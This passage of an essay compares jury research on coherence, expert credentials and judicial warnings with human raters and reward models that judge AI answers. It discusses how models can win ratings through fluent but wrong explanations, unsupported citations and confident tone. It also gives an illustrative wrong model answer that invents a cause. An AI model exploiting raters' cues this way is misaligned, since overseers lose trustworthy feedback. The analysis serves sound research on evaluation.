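Most of the change in their experiments came before people committed to a verdict, as Simon notes in another 2004 paper, so these shifts are not merely excuses for a decision already made. According to *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, participants who changed their preferred verdict also changed their view of the facts to match.

A murder trial that Griffin discusses shows how one piece of evidence can fit opposite stories. Julie Jensen of Wisconsin died of poisoning in 1998, leaving a letter that named her husband as the "first suspect" if anything happened to her. The prosecution read it as the letter of a frightened wife, while in her husband's account she had planned to kill herself and frame him. The jurors who convicted him in 2008 still considered the letter the most important evidence, and one called it a "clear road map".

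The two theories agree on most of this, and the experiments don't clearly favour either. *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?* reports a more worrying result for anyone who collects judgements. It varied the probabilities attached to the evidence while keeping the overall pattern of facts the same, and even very large changes did not affect how often people convicted. Coherence can therefore make people insensitive to the strength of evidence as well as biased towards one side.

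### When coherence is a good sign

Building a story is still a sensible way to handle evidence whose parts depend on each other. A motive means little without an opportunity, and a juror who tries to connect them may notice that the times don't match. A true account is also easier to keep consistent than a lie, because real events can't contradict each other.

Coherence is better evidence that an answer is right when fewer wrong answers are coherent. Suppose that 90% of right answers are coherent but only 45% of wrong ones are. A rater who starts with even odds should then give a coherent answer a 67% chance of being right, since coherence is twice as common among right answers. If training makes 90% of wrong answers coherent as well, that chance falls back to 50%, and coherence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, though the rater still relies on it.

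Something similar happened in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, where training made the model's arguments more consistent but barely changed how often its answers were correct.

### Fluent explanations and the people who check them

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured how explanations affect people trying to catch errors. Eighty participants each judged 20 claims, half of them false, which other people had written to be hard to check. One group saw only the claim, another also saw passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw the claim with an explanation by ChatGPT, which had read the same passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly. A fourth group saw both the passages and the explanation, and a fifth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

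| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's single explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people judged claims about as accurately with explanations as with the passages (74% and 73%, against 59% unaided), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than with no help. They often said they had found the wrong explanation convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself, so checking for consistency catches some errors. Each group had only 16 people, and the model is long obsolete. Newer models probably contradict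 themselves less, which would make their remaining errors harder to spot.

Giving people both sides protected them against wrong explanations but reduced the benefit of right ones. Based on the figures in the table, the two-sided version produces more correct judgements only if the single explanation would be right less than 60% of the time. A developer might therefore use it only for questions on which the model is unreliable.

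*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used problems that most participants could not solve. Secondary-school graduates judged AI answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people. The last column gives d′, the sensitivity measure introduced earlier, calculated from the two acceptance rates.

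| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues' numbers don't support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, and its d′ is at least as high as that of the arguments. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point drop in the last row could be chance.

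Participants said in 83% of cases that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 72% for the two-sided version and 57% for the full reasoning. But a different model wrote the one-sided argument afterwards, so it was not a record of how the first model had reached its answer. Raters asked which explanation is more helpful would probably choose the one-sided argument, and a reward model trained on their choices would give higher scores to advocacy than to explanations that make errors easier to find.

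People also notice some kinds of flaw more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into some examples of AI reasoning about moral situations shown in pictures. They showed 800 people one example each and asked whether the reasoning contained a mistake. People flagged 69% of the examples with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the examples with sound reasoning. Confident wording made people less likely to flag an error, and those who missed an error agreed with the model almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

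In the story model's terms, readers are fairly good at checking consistency but poor at checking completeness. They may fill a gap themselves, as jurors do, without noticing. Park and colleagues add that some omitted steps may have seemed too obvious to mention. But missing steps were also the most common reasoning error in the six models they examined.

AI judges had the same weakness, though its size depended on their instructions. When asked generally to find errors, a judge caught 31% of the omissions. Giving it a list of possible error types raised this to 79%, while the share of sound chains it wrongly flagged stayed at 20%. When told to look specifically for omissions, it caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound chains, which means that much of the extra detection came from flagging chains more readily, whether or not they were sound.

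### A wrong answer that fits

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks why visits fell by a third in March. She writes that a new design went live on 2 March, that the fall began the next day and that visits from phones fell most. A model replies:

*The new pages load slowly on phones, so many visitors leave before they see anything. That explains why the fall began straight after the launch and why phones are worst affected. Search engines also rank slow sites lower, which has kept visits down since.*

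The phone version of the new pages lacks the small program that counts visits. As many people visit as before, and the shop's records show that sales to phone users haven't changed.

The reply covers every fact in the question and contains no contradiction. It is plausible because slow pages do drive visitors away. It is also complete, with a cause, a mechanism and a lasting effect, although the model invented the slow loading that connects the launch to the fall. The explanation seems unique because the reply offers no other.

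Consistency, plausibility and completeness depend on the text and on what the reader already believes, so a model's answer can have all three and still be wrong. Coverage is harder to fake, but only when the rater can see the evidence. The sales records would reveal the error in this answer, but a rater who has only the question won't notice that they are missing. A rater who knows about visit counters might think of the rival explanation, but would have to do so unprompted.

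### Two accounts of equal coherence

In the order experiment, story order helped each side, and the two advantages nearly cancelled when both sides had it. The advantage of a well-told story can also cancel in a pairwise comparison when both answers have one, much as the effect of a shared anchor does. Suppose a good story adds 1.0 to an answer's score, and the right answer would lead by 0.4 if both were equally well told. The right answer then wins 60% of the time if both have a good story, but only 35% if just the wrong answer has one.

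Raters already see two answers, but the second often isn't a rival account. Two replies from the same model may both give slow pages as the cause, and the rater then chooses between two versions of one mistake. Courts leave the rival account to an opponent. To get the benefit of one, a developer would have to select pairs that reach different conclusions and make sure each conclusion has a good case. A weak alternative could even strengthen the wrong answer, as the weak defence story strengthened the prosecution.

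When both accounts are equally coherent, neither has an unfair advantage, but the rater still needs some way to tell which is true. In a study by Si and colleagues, participants who read arguments for both sides of claims that ChatGPT had misjudged were right 56% of the time, not much better than guessing.

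## How credentials and technical language affect belief in experts

When two accounts are equally coherent, a juror may choose between them by deciding which expert to believe. Degrees, job titles and years of practice can help, because people trained in a subject usually know more about it. But both sides can hire experts with impressive credentials, and a distinguished scientist can present a bad study. A chatbot has no degree, but its answers can seem more authoritative if they cite research or use technical terms.

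### Two routes to persuasion

*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) describes two theories of when people rely on credentials. In both, people can be persuaded by examining the content of a message (the central route), which takes effort, or by using cues about its source (the peripheral route), which is quicker. The elaboration likelihood model assumes that people take one route or the other, while the heuristic-systematic model allows them to take both at once. In either theory, people examine the content if they are willing and able to, and otherwise rely on cues.

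People differ in their inclination to think hard, which psychologists call "need for cognition" and measure with questionnaires. Salerno and colleagues review mock trials in which the validity of an expert's procedures influenced only jurors with a high need for cognition, while the credibility of the source influenced only people with a low one. In their own experiment, two experts disagreed and one had better research. Participants with a high need for cognition were better at noticing the difference in quality, and more often sided with the expert with the better research.

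Jurors' ability to evaluate expert evidence depends partly on how it is presented. When an expert uses complex language, mock jurors are less likely to recognise flaws in the evidence and more likely to rely on the expert's credentials, fee and frequency of testifying. These facts have some value, and judges tell jurors to consider credentials, but they mislead jurors when they distract them from the quality of the evidence.

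### Credentials in a trial about chemicals

In *Complex scientific testimony* (1996), Cooper, Bennett and Sukel tested whether credentials matter more when testimony is complex. They showed 54 mock jurors a videotaped civil trial in which two scientists testified about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused the plaintiff's illness. They varied how complex one scientist's testimony was and how strong his credentials were.

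The results matched the theories' predictions. The expert with stronger credentials was more persuasive when the testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, the mock jurors relied mainly on its content, and credentials had little effect.

But the experiment had only 13 or 14 people in each of its four combinations. If about half of such a group found for the plaintiff, the margin of error would be roughly 27 percentage points either way. The main finding compares the effect of credentials in two conditions, so its margin of error would be about 53 points. The participants also filled in attitude scales, which carry more information than a single verdict, but a result from so few people still needs support from larger experiments.

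### Satisfying explanations

*The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) is a much larger test of a slightly different question. Its three studies had 464, 651 and 738 online participants, 1,853 in all. The case came from a real 1980s murder in which the accused was a highway patrol officer. An expert testified that the officer's DNA matched touch DNA (traces left by touching something) on the handle of the victim's car door.

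The researchers kept the evidence the same but gave the expert either a doctorate or a bachelor's degree. In the first two studies, the expert had either processed the evidence personally or supervised the laboratory that did. The second and third studies also varied the expert's gender. In all three, participants rated how satisfying they found the explanation on a seven-point scale.

Participants who were more satisfied rated the expert as more knowledgeable and were more likely to convict. Each additional point of satisfaction was associated with 1.88 times the odds of a guilty verdict in the first study, 1.53 times in the second and 1.44 times in the third. A doctorate made the expert seem more knowledgeable in every study but had no reliable effect on verdicts. Contact with the evidence affected verdicts in the first study but not in the second. The expert's gender didn't affect verdicts,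 and participants never rated women as less expert than men.

The first two studies measured satisfaction without manipulating it, so they can't show that it caused the verdicts. Participants also gave their verdict before they rated the explanation. Someone who had just voted to convict may have found the testimony more satisfying for that reason, as Simon's theory of coherence-based reasoning would predict.

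In the third study, Gittings and colleagues changed the explanation itself. Half the participants read the original testimony. The other half read a version that gave the same conclusion for the same reasons but was more casual, less confident and less clear, with the expert often saying "like". Both versions were about 850 words long.

The clearer version raised average satisfaction from 5.67 to 6.06 and perceived expertise by about a third of a point, but it had no detectable overall effect on verdicts. Gittings and colleagues report an indirect effect, in which clearer wording increased perceived expertise and greater perceived expertise went with more guilty verdicts. They randomly assigned only the wording, though, so the link between perceived expertise and verdicts is a correlation, and participants rated expertise after they voted.

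The third study also does not show that wording leaves verdicts unchanged. If the measured link between satisfaction and verdicts were entirely causal, the 0.39-point gain in satisfaction would add about 0.14 to the log odds of conviction. That would raise the conviction rate by about 3.5 percentage points if half the participants would otherwise convict. With 738 participants, the margin of error on the difference in conviction rates is about 7 points, so the study would probably have missed an effect of that size.

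These results don't contradict the trial about PCBs. Gittings and colleagues had made the original testimony as clear and free of jargon as the subject allowed, and people who can follow an explanation have less need to rely on the expert's credentials. They also varied the expert's degree on its own, whereas many earlier researchers had varied education together with prestige, experience or age. An experiment with samples as large as theirs and deliberately technical testimony would better test the earlier finding.

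Clearer wording could still affect reward models, even though it had no apparent effect on verdicts in this experiment. A satisfying explanation helps a lawyer only if it changes the verdict, but a rater has to say which answer is better, so satisfaction can affect the training data directly. Clear explanations deserve some reward because people need to understand an answer to use it. But in the experiment, clearer wording also made the expert seem more knowledgeable, even though the evidence was the same.

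### Science that jurors can't assess

Jurors might be right to ignore an expert's doctorate if they paid attention to better signs of reliability instead. *Communicating Forensic Science* (Schweitzer, 2016) reports three experiments that tested whether they do, with 904 people online and 876 in person. The in-person participants watched 35- to 40-minute videos and then deliberated. One trial depended on a bite mark and the other on fingerprints.

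The first experiment varied the expert's experience, the sophistication of the technology and whether scientists had tested the method. Experience had the strongest influence on how credible the forensic evidence seemed, although it did not directly affect verdicts. Testing made no overall difference, and the third experiment, with 491 people, again found no effect of it. Yet testing shows whether a method works, while Schweitzer knows of no evidence that more experienced forensic scientists are more accurate.

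In the two trials, admitting that errors can occur made the bite-mark evidence less convincing but the fingerprint evidence slightly more convincing. Schweitzer suggests that jurors interpreted the admission based on what they already believed about each technique.

Other experiments tested whether jurors notice flaws in a study when an expert describes it. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) had 248 jury-eligible adults read about a study that was either sound or had one of three flaws: no control group, a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or an experimenter whose expectations could have influenced the participants. The mock jurors noticed only the missing control group.

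McAuliff and Duckworth found the same in *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), with 223 members of the public and a case about child sexual abuse. The defence expert described his own research on witnesses' memory and suggestibility. Participants rated the sound study more highly than the one with no control group, but not than the studies with the other two flaws. Perhaps many people have learned that an experiment needs a comparison group, but to spot a confound they have to think of another cause themselves. Judges also struggle to tell sound science from flawed science, according to research that Gittings and colleagues cite.

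Scientific training helps people recognise some signs of quality. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) compared people with doctorates to lay people, in four samples of about 90 participants each. Participants read short criminal cases with summaries of false-memory research that favoured the suspect. Both groups trusted a study of about 1,000 people more than a study of about ten. Neither group trusted a study more because it was preregistered, meaning that its research plan was published in advance. Only people with doctorates trusted replications and meta-analyses more than single studies.

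None of these features changed how guilty either group thought the suspect was. The experiment shows that people can recognise better evidence without using it in their decision. But the cases were brief and the decisions had no consequences, so it doesn't show how a jury would use such research.

A rater often has less information than these mock jurors, because an answer may mention a study in half a sentence without describing its method. A model can easily exploit even a sensible preference for large samples, since it can write "a study of 1,000 people" as easily as "a study of ten".

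### Citations as borrowed authority

A citation works partly like a credential because it suggests that someone who knows the subject supports the claim, but unlike a credential, it also shows the reader where to check. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues tested whether invented references sway human and AI judges. Larger collections of votes now show how people respond to citations in answers from real systems.

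*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who asked a question and compared answers from two chatbots with web search, then added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model. For about 800 conversations, it also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) ran a similar analysis of more than 20,000 votes on answers to scientific questions. Its initial 102 voters were researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. The table shows how much each feature added to an answer's score.

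| Feature of the answer | Search Arena (general users) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (including contradicting ones) |
| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

In Search Arena, having one standardised unit more citations corresponds to a 55% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer. Irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones. Some irrelevant citations linked to pages on a related topic, and others accompanied claims that differed subtly from the source, so a user would have had to read the page to notice. Users also favoured answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media over those that cited Wikipedia, which they disfavoured. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's articles are often too broad for the question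 or not recent enough.

The researchers in SciArena seem more discerning, but their expertise may not be the only reason. Both models they compared received the same passages from scientific papers, and Zhao and colleagues removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points. The questions were also different.

These figures are correlations, and they can change when an analysis includes more features. Hou, Daumé and colleagues re-analysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026). They separated the number of citations from the variety of sources, and controlled for how much content each answer had that the other lacked. The small preference for more citations then reversed. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one with more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. The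 preference for longer answers disappeared. The Search Arena figures might also change under the same analysis.

Hou and colleagues also examined 169 comparisons by doctoral-level annotators from another dataset, ResearchQA. These annotators penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, which is sensible because a mismatch can reveal an invented source. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10 points, but an increase of one standard deviation in length raised it by 21 points. Longer answers may have been better, though such a large effect suggests that length can sway even people with years of training.

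Of the habits a model could learn from raters who can't judge the content, the evidence is strongest for adding citations, whether or not they support its claims. Naboulsi found more invented citations after the later stages of training, but didn't establish the cause. A model could also learn to sound like a good teacher, since the same expert seemed more knowledgeable when the wording was clearer.

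The evidence that technical language affects belief is weaker. Gittings and colleagues found no consistent evidence in earlier research that either simpler or more complex testimony is more persuasive. Zhao and colleagues read 200 comparisons involving o3, an OpenAI model that did well in their rankings, and listed precise professional terminology among its strengths. Such precision is useful to researchers who know the terms, but for a rater who doesn't, it may make the answer harder to check and its citations more influential, as complex testimony made credentials more influential in the trial about PCBs. A developer could test this by varying the difficulty of the language and the number of irrelevant citations in the same set of answers.

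### What specialist raters can fix

Experts do notice things that other raters miss. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares how experts and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) judge replies to someone with a problem. In 48% of the conversations with a reply that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The 48% figure partly depends on how many crowdworkers judged each reply, because a larger group is more likely to include one who misreads it.

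Developers have to identify specialists first, and credentials can mislead them just as they can mislead jurors. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports a test in which people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who called themselves experts in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, and the others 69.0%. Local students with relevant expertise reached 80.8%, although English was not their first language. The crowdworkers may have misunderstood what kind of expertise the researchers meant. The researchers would have learned more from a short test with known answers than from the crowdworkers' descriptions of themselves.

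A specialist in one subject may also know little more than a lay person about another. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts, four of them with doctorates, to compare long AI-written reports on computer science. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. The experts agreed on only 55% of the pairwise comparisons when a tie declared by just one expert counted as disagreement, and on 83% when those cases received half credit.

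Hwang and colleagues had experts mark irrelevant passages in reports on two sets of questions. The first set was in or near their field, and the experts had written the second themselves on topics they knew intimately. When an AI judge disagreed with them, they saw its reasons and could reconsider. They insisted on their own answer 15–17% of the time for both sets. Otherwise, they adopted the AI's judgement more often on the first set. On the questions they had written, they usually called the difference a matter of opinion. Only four or five people took part, but the pattern fits the two-route theories, because people deferred to the AI more when they knew less.

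Specialists are also expensive, so a developer may combine their votes with those of other raters. The figures in the table allow a rough calculation of how many specialist votes would be enough. If researchers cast a share s of the votes, irrelevant citations stop raising an answer's score when

0.27(1 − s) − 0.154s = 0,

which gives s = 0.64. Nearly two-thirds of the votes would have to come from researchers. The two platforms differ in too many ways for this to be a target, but it shows that a small number of specialists won't correct the preferences of a much larger group. A developer would do better to send them the questions that others can't judge, and to leave those questions out of the general queue.

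Even if specialists judged every answer correctly, the reward model might not learn what they know. In both datasets that Hou and colleagues analysed, the human judges could open the cited sources, but a reward model usually sees only the text. Hou and colleagues tested four AI judges, including one trained as a reward model, by altering the references in one of two answers. Shuffling the words of titles or changing the years of publication made the judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to prefer that answer. Swapping the links so that they no longer matched the titles beside them changed this likelihood by only 2 to 4 points. Wrong years in the past even hurt an answer more than impossible years in the future did.

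The judges evidently responded to the appearance of references, but they could not check the sources. A specialist may reject an answer because its source contradicts it, but a reward model that never sees the source can learn only from how the answer looks. To preserve the specialist's judgement, the developer has to give the reward model the cited passages too.

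## Warnings, instructions and training

Specialists are too expensive to judge every answer, so a developer may try to make ordinary raters harder to fool by telling them what to watch for. Courts have long given juries such warnings because it costs little for a judge to read them out. Psychologists have extensively tested warnings about eyewitness evidence, and much of the recent work concerns an instruction that New Jersey introduced in 2012.

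### The New Jersey instruction

The instruction comes from a case about a killing in Camden on New Year's Day 2003. A stranger had held a gun on the witness, James Womble, in a dark hallway. Thirteen days later, Womble couldn't settle on a photograph until two investigators intervened and encouraged him to choose. His identification led the New Jersey Supreme Court, in *State v. Larry R. Henderson* (2011), to review the law on eyewitnesses as a whole. The court appointed a retired judge, who heard seven experts and gathered hundreds of studies. The court concluded that people don't intuitively understand how memory fails, and ordered a fuller instruction to explain it. It expected this instruction to reduce the need for expert witnesses.

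In the version published as New Jersey Courts' *Identification* (2020), the judge tells jurors that memory is not like a video recording and goes through the factors that matter in the case. These include conditions during the crime, such as stress, distance, lighting and the presence of a weapon, as well as police procedure. For example, the officer who runs a lineup should not know which person is the suspect, and the lineup should include at least six people. The judge also says that some research has found very confident witnesses to be more accurate, but that confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". This is too sweeping, because Wixted and Wells found that witnesses who were sure immediately after a fair lineup were usually right. Jurors who follow the instruction may therefore ignore one of their best clues.

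*The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) tested the instruction on 335 people recruited online. They watched a roughly 35-minute video of a robbery and murder trial that depended on one witness. In the strong version of the case, the police had followed good practice. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, asked leading questions, showed five photographs instead of eight and confirmed the witness's choice afterwards. The judge read either the New Jersey instruction or a much shorter one modelled on Florida's.

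With the short instruction, 26% of the mock jurors convicted on the strong evidence and 23% on the weak. With the New Jersey instruction, 12% convicted on the strong evidence and 9% on the weak. Conviction rates were about 14 percentage points lower with the New Jersey instruction, whether or not the police had done their job properly.

Papailiou and colleagues conclude that the instruction made jurors more sceptical but no more sensitive to the strength of the evidence. The evidence for scepticism is good, but the evidence against a gain in sensitivity is weaker because few people in any group convicted. The results are also consistent with the instruction reducing the odds of conviction four times as much for weak evidence as for strong evidence.

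### Tests with similar results

Older warnings had done no better. American courts have used the Telfaire instruction, a short list of things to consider about an eyewitness, since the 1970s. In an experiment by Greene that Papailiou and colleagues describe, the instruction reduced convictions from 41% to 7% when the evidence was strong and left them at 3% when it was weak, so jurors given the instruction barely distinguished the two cases.

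Other tests of the New Jersey instruction mostly agree with the 2015 result. *Henderson Instructions* (Dillon, Jones and colleagues, 2017) showed a simulated trial to 468 adults. The instruction made them more sceptical of the identification in general, but did not affect their verdicts. *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony* (Jones, Bergold and colleagues, 2017) found that no version of the instruction affected verdicts. Mock jurors already took account of how well the police had run the identification, but not of how well the witness could see the crime. Neither instructions nor an expert changed that.

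In these experiments, good evidence means an identification made under good conditions. Skalon and Beaudry (2020), in *The effectiveness of judicial instructions on eyewitness evidence in sensitizing jurors*, instead used recordings of 16 real eyewitnesses whose accuracy they knew. Their 232 participants believed accurate witnesses more than inaccurate ones as long as the police had not steered the witness. Instructions from the Australian state of Victoria did not improve participants' judgement. When the police had steered the witness, people who read the instructions were more willing to believe the identification than people who didn't, which Skalon and Beaudry suspect was due to confusion.

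### Directions that explain the reasons

A few experiments did find improved sensitivity. In a study of 293 students, Pawlenko and colleagues replaced the judge's warning with 24 slides on what makes an identification reliable. Students who saw the slides convicted 55% of the time when the evidence was strong and 16% when it was weak. Students given standard instructions convicted around 30% of the time in both cases.

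In *Evaluating witness testimony*, Helm (2021) tested whether a judge's direction could work in the same way. She gave 411 British adults a short written case, loosely based on the case of Sam Hallam, whose murder conviction an English court quashed in 2012. In the strong version, two witnesses independently linked the defendant to the killing straight away. In the weak version, neither mentioned him at first. The first witness identified him after seeing him in the street the next day, and the second did so after hearing his name from the first. Helm showed the weak version to eight memory researchers, and all of them would have acquitted.

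Participants received no direction, a basic one or a "training direction". In the basic direction, the judge warned that honest and convincing witnesses can be wrong, and that a witness may mistake someone seen elsewhere for the culprit. The training direction covered similar points and also explained how researchers know this. It described experiments in which people formed false memories, and explained how a witness can confuse two sources of a memory. Participants received both directions before the evidence, although judges usually give theirs afterwards.

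The training direction reduced convictions on the weak evidence from 41% to 24% and left those on the strong evidence almost unchanged, at 72% and 73%. It also improved people's knowledge, with the share who agreed that witnesses sometimes pick out a person they have seen in another context rising from 49% to 71%. The basic direction had no reliable effect on knowledge or on verdicts.

The table compares four of these experiments. For the New Jersey instruction and the slides, "without" means a standard instruction. The values of d′, the measure of sensitivity, are calculated from the conviction rates by counting a conviction on strong evidence as a correct acceptance and a conviction on weak evidence as a mistaken one.

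| What jurors received | Strong / weak evidence, without | Strong / weak evidence, with | d′ without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telfaire instruction | 41% / 3% | 7% / 3% | 1.65 → 0.41 |
| New Jersey instruction | 26% / 23% | 12% / 9% | 0.10 → 0.17 |
| Slides | about 30% / 30% | 55% / 16% | about 0 → 1.12 |
| Training direction | 72% / 41% | 73% / 24% | 0.81 → 1.34 |

Helm's result is promising but uncertain. The test of whether the direction affected weak cases more than strong ones gave p = 0.096, so a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The direction also explained almost exactly the kind of error that spoiled the weak evidence. A judge who doesn't know what has gone wrong would have to cover many kinds of error, and jurors might find it harder to recognise the relevant one.

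Larger experiments support giving jurors reasons. Garrett, Crozier and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitizing jurors to eyewitness confidence using "reason-based" judicial instructions*, had a judge explain briefly why jurors should discount how sure a witness sounds in court and look instead at how sure she was at the lineup, which is a better clue. Among 2,911 participants, those who heard the reasons together with a direct instruction to use them were better at telling reliable witnesses from unreliable ones.

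Massachusetts has partly followed this advice. The Supreme Judicial Court's *Model Jury Instructions on Eyewitness Identification* (2026) are shorter and plainer than the previous set and give more reasons, and the court cites the work of Garrett and colleagues. Judges now tell jurors to be especially careful with courtroom confidence if the witness was less sure at first. But judges also say it is wrong to assume that confidence generally goes with accuracy, which again discourages jurors from using a good early statement.

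Researchers disagree on whether a judge should tailor the warning to the case. Papailiou and colleagues suggest that judges could leave out the part about lineups when the police ran a good one. Convictions would then depend more on the quality of the evidence, but only because the judge had assessed it for the jury. Angela Jones got better results by making the instruction general instead. In her dissertation, *Sensitizing Jurors to Factors Influencing the Accuracy of Eyewitness Identification* (2015), she condensed the New Jersey instruction and added prompts about how each factor affects accuracy. Mock jurors then took more account of how well the witness had been able to see. *Eyewitness Identification Jury Instructions* likewise reports the greatest sensitivity among people who heard about every factor and assessed the evidence before giving a verdict. This may be because jurors who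 hear only about selected problems take the selection as a hint that the witness is unreliable.

### Why knowing about a bias is not enough

People can't correct for an influence they don't notice. Many American courts now show jurors a video or read them an instruction about implicit bias, which is prejudice that works without a person's awareness. *White Participants' Perceptions of Implicit Bias Interventions in U.S. Courts* (Lawrence, Gittings and colleagues, 2025) reports little evidence that this makes decisions fairer. In the paper's own mock civil trial, a judge's instruction made White participants more likely to find for a Black plaintiff, but the video did not. Neither weakened the link between participants' racial attitudes and their verdicts, so the instruction may have made people want to look fair without changing how they judged the case.

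Even people who accept that they are biased have to guess how much to correct. Judges in New Jersey tell jurors that high levels of stress can impair an identification, but not what counts as high. Papailiou and colleagues suggest that jurors who are unsure about such a threshold assume the evidence fails it, which would explain why they also discounted the strong evidence. This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the rules were clear. Jurors were told that a lineup needs at least six photographs, yet those who had seen a lineup with five still convicted almost as often as those who had seen one with eight.

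Applying a general rule to a particular case seems to be difficult in itself. Jones, Bergold and Penrod (2020) varied eight features of an identification one at a time, and none affected mock jurors, with or without instructions. Instructions helped only when the researchers combined several features into an extremely good or extremely bad identification. An answer from a good language model will seldom have so many visible faults at once.

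Some warnings make little impression on jurors. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory and decision-making*, a judge warned mock jurors about misinformation, but the warning did not affect their memory errors or decisions. Only 6.5% mentioned it when they summarised the instructions, and a quarter did not remember it when asked directly. The timing of a warning may also matter. If jurors build a story as they hear the evidence, a warning at the end of the trial has to change a story they have already accepted. Helm argues that jurors may then heed the warning only where it suits their conclusion.

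### General doubt cancels out

A court may want jurors to be more sceptical even if they get no better at telling strong evidence from weak. If convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, an instruction that halves all convictions could be an improvement. But a rater choosing between two responses has no option equivalent to acquittal.

Suppose a warning lowers a rater's opinion of every answer by k. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing answer A becomes

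σ((r_A − k) − (r_B − k)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

which is what it was before. This holds for every pair, so the expected votes are the same, the reward model learns the same scores and the language model receives the same training. It doesn't matter if k is large, or if it differs between raters or from one day to the next, because the same rater judges both answers at the same time.

Doubt might instead shrink the differences that raters see. If it multiplies every lead by m, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(m(r_A − r_B)). With m = 0.5, an answer that leads by one point wins 62% of the time instead of 73%, but the order of the answers stays the same. Halving every lead has the same effect as doubling β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, in the formula for the best possible trained model. The confident wrong answer whose share rose to 95% in the earlier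 example would reach only 82%. But the model would also learn less from the raters' good judgements, and a developer who halved β to speed up learning would cancel the whole effect.

The formula Φ(d′/√2) converts the courtroom results into the probability that a rater who sees a strong and a weak case side by side would pick the stronger. At the sensitivity (d′) that Papailiou and colleagues measured, the rater would be right 53% of the time with the short instruction and 55% with New Jersey's, even though New Jersey's more than halved convictions. Helm's training direction hardly changed verdicts on strong evidence, yet it would raise the rater's accuracy from 72% to 83%. A developer who chose between New Jersey's instruction and Helm's direction by counting how often people say "I don't believe this" could easily pick New Jersey's, although Helm's improves accuracy more.

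General doubt still matters when raters score answers one at a time. If a developer keeps only answers that score at least four out of five, a warning that lowers every score by half a point will change which answers pass. It will also distort any comparison between the scores of raters who heard the warning and those who didn't. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which contributed to the GPT-4o episode, are also judgements of single answers.

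### Doubt about a single cue

Doubt about a cue doesn't cancel out when only one answer has that cue, but warnings about confidence alone have had mixed results in research on juries. *Keep it simple* (Lockamyeir, Carlson and colleagues, 2023) concluded that concise instructions may help jurors give less weight to a witness's confidence in court. Pennekamp and Rubínová (2025) tested one warning about how confidence relates to accuracy and another about how differently people interpret expressions of confidence. Neither changed how credible mock jurors found the witness (*Effects of Jury Warnings on Perceptions of Eyewitness Credibility and Defendant Guilt*).

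Even a warning that works can go too far. Let t be the weight a rater gives to a confident tone, c the weight given to correctness, and δ the amount that the warning takes off every confident answer. A confident wrong answer leads a hedged right one by t − δ − c, which should be negative. A confident right answer leads a hedged wrong one by t − δ + c, which should be positive. Both conditions hold only if

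t − c < δ < t + c.

In the example from the beginning, t was 0.5. For raters who could barely check the answers, c was 0.2, so the correction has to fall between 0.3 and 0.7. A smaller correction leaves them favouring confident errors, and a larger one makes them favour timid errors. For raters who could check, c was 1.0, and any correction up to 1.5 is harmless, including none at all. The raters who most need a warning therefore have the least room for error in applying it, and nobody can tell them the value of t without measuring it.

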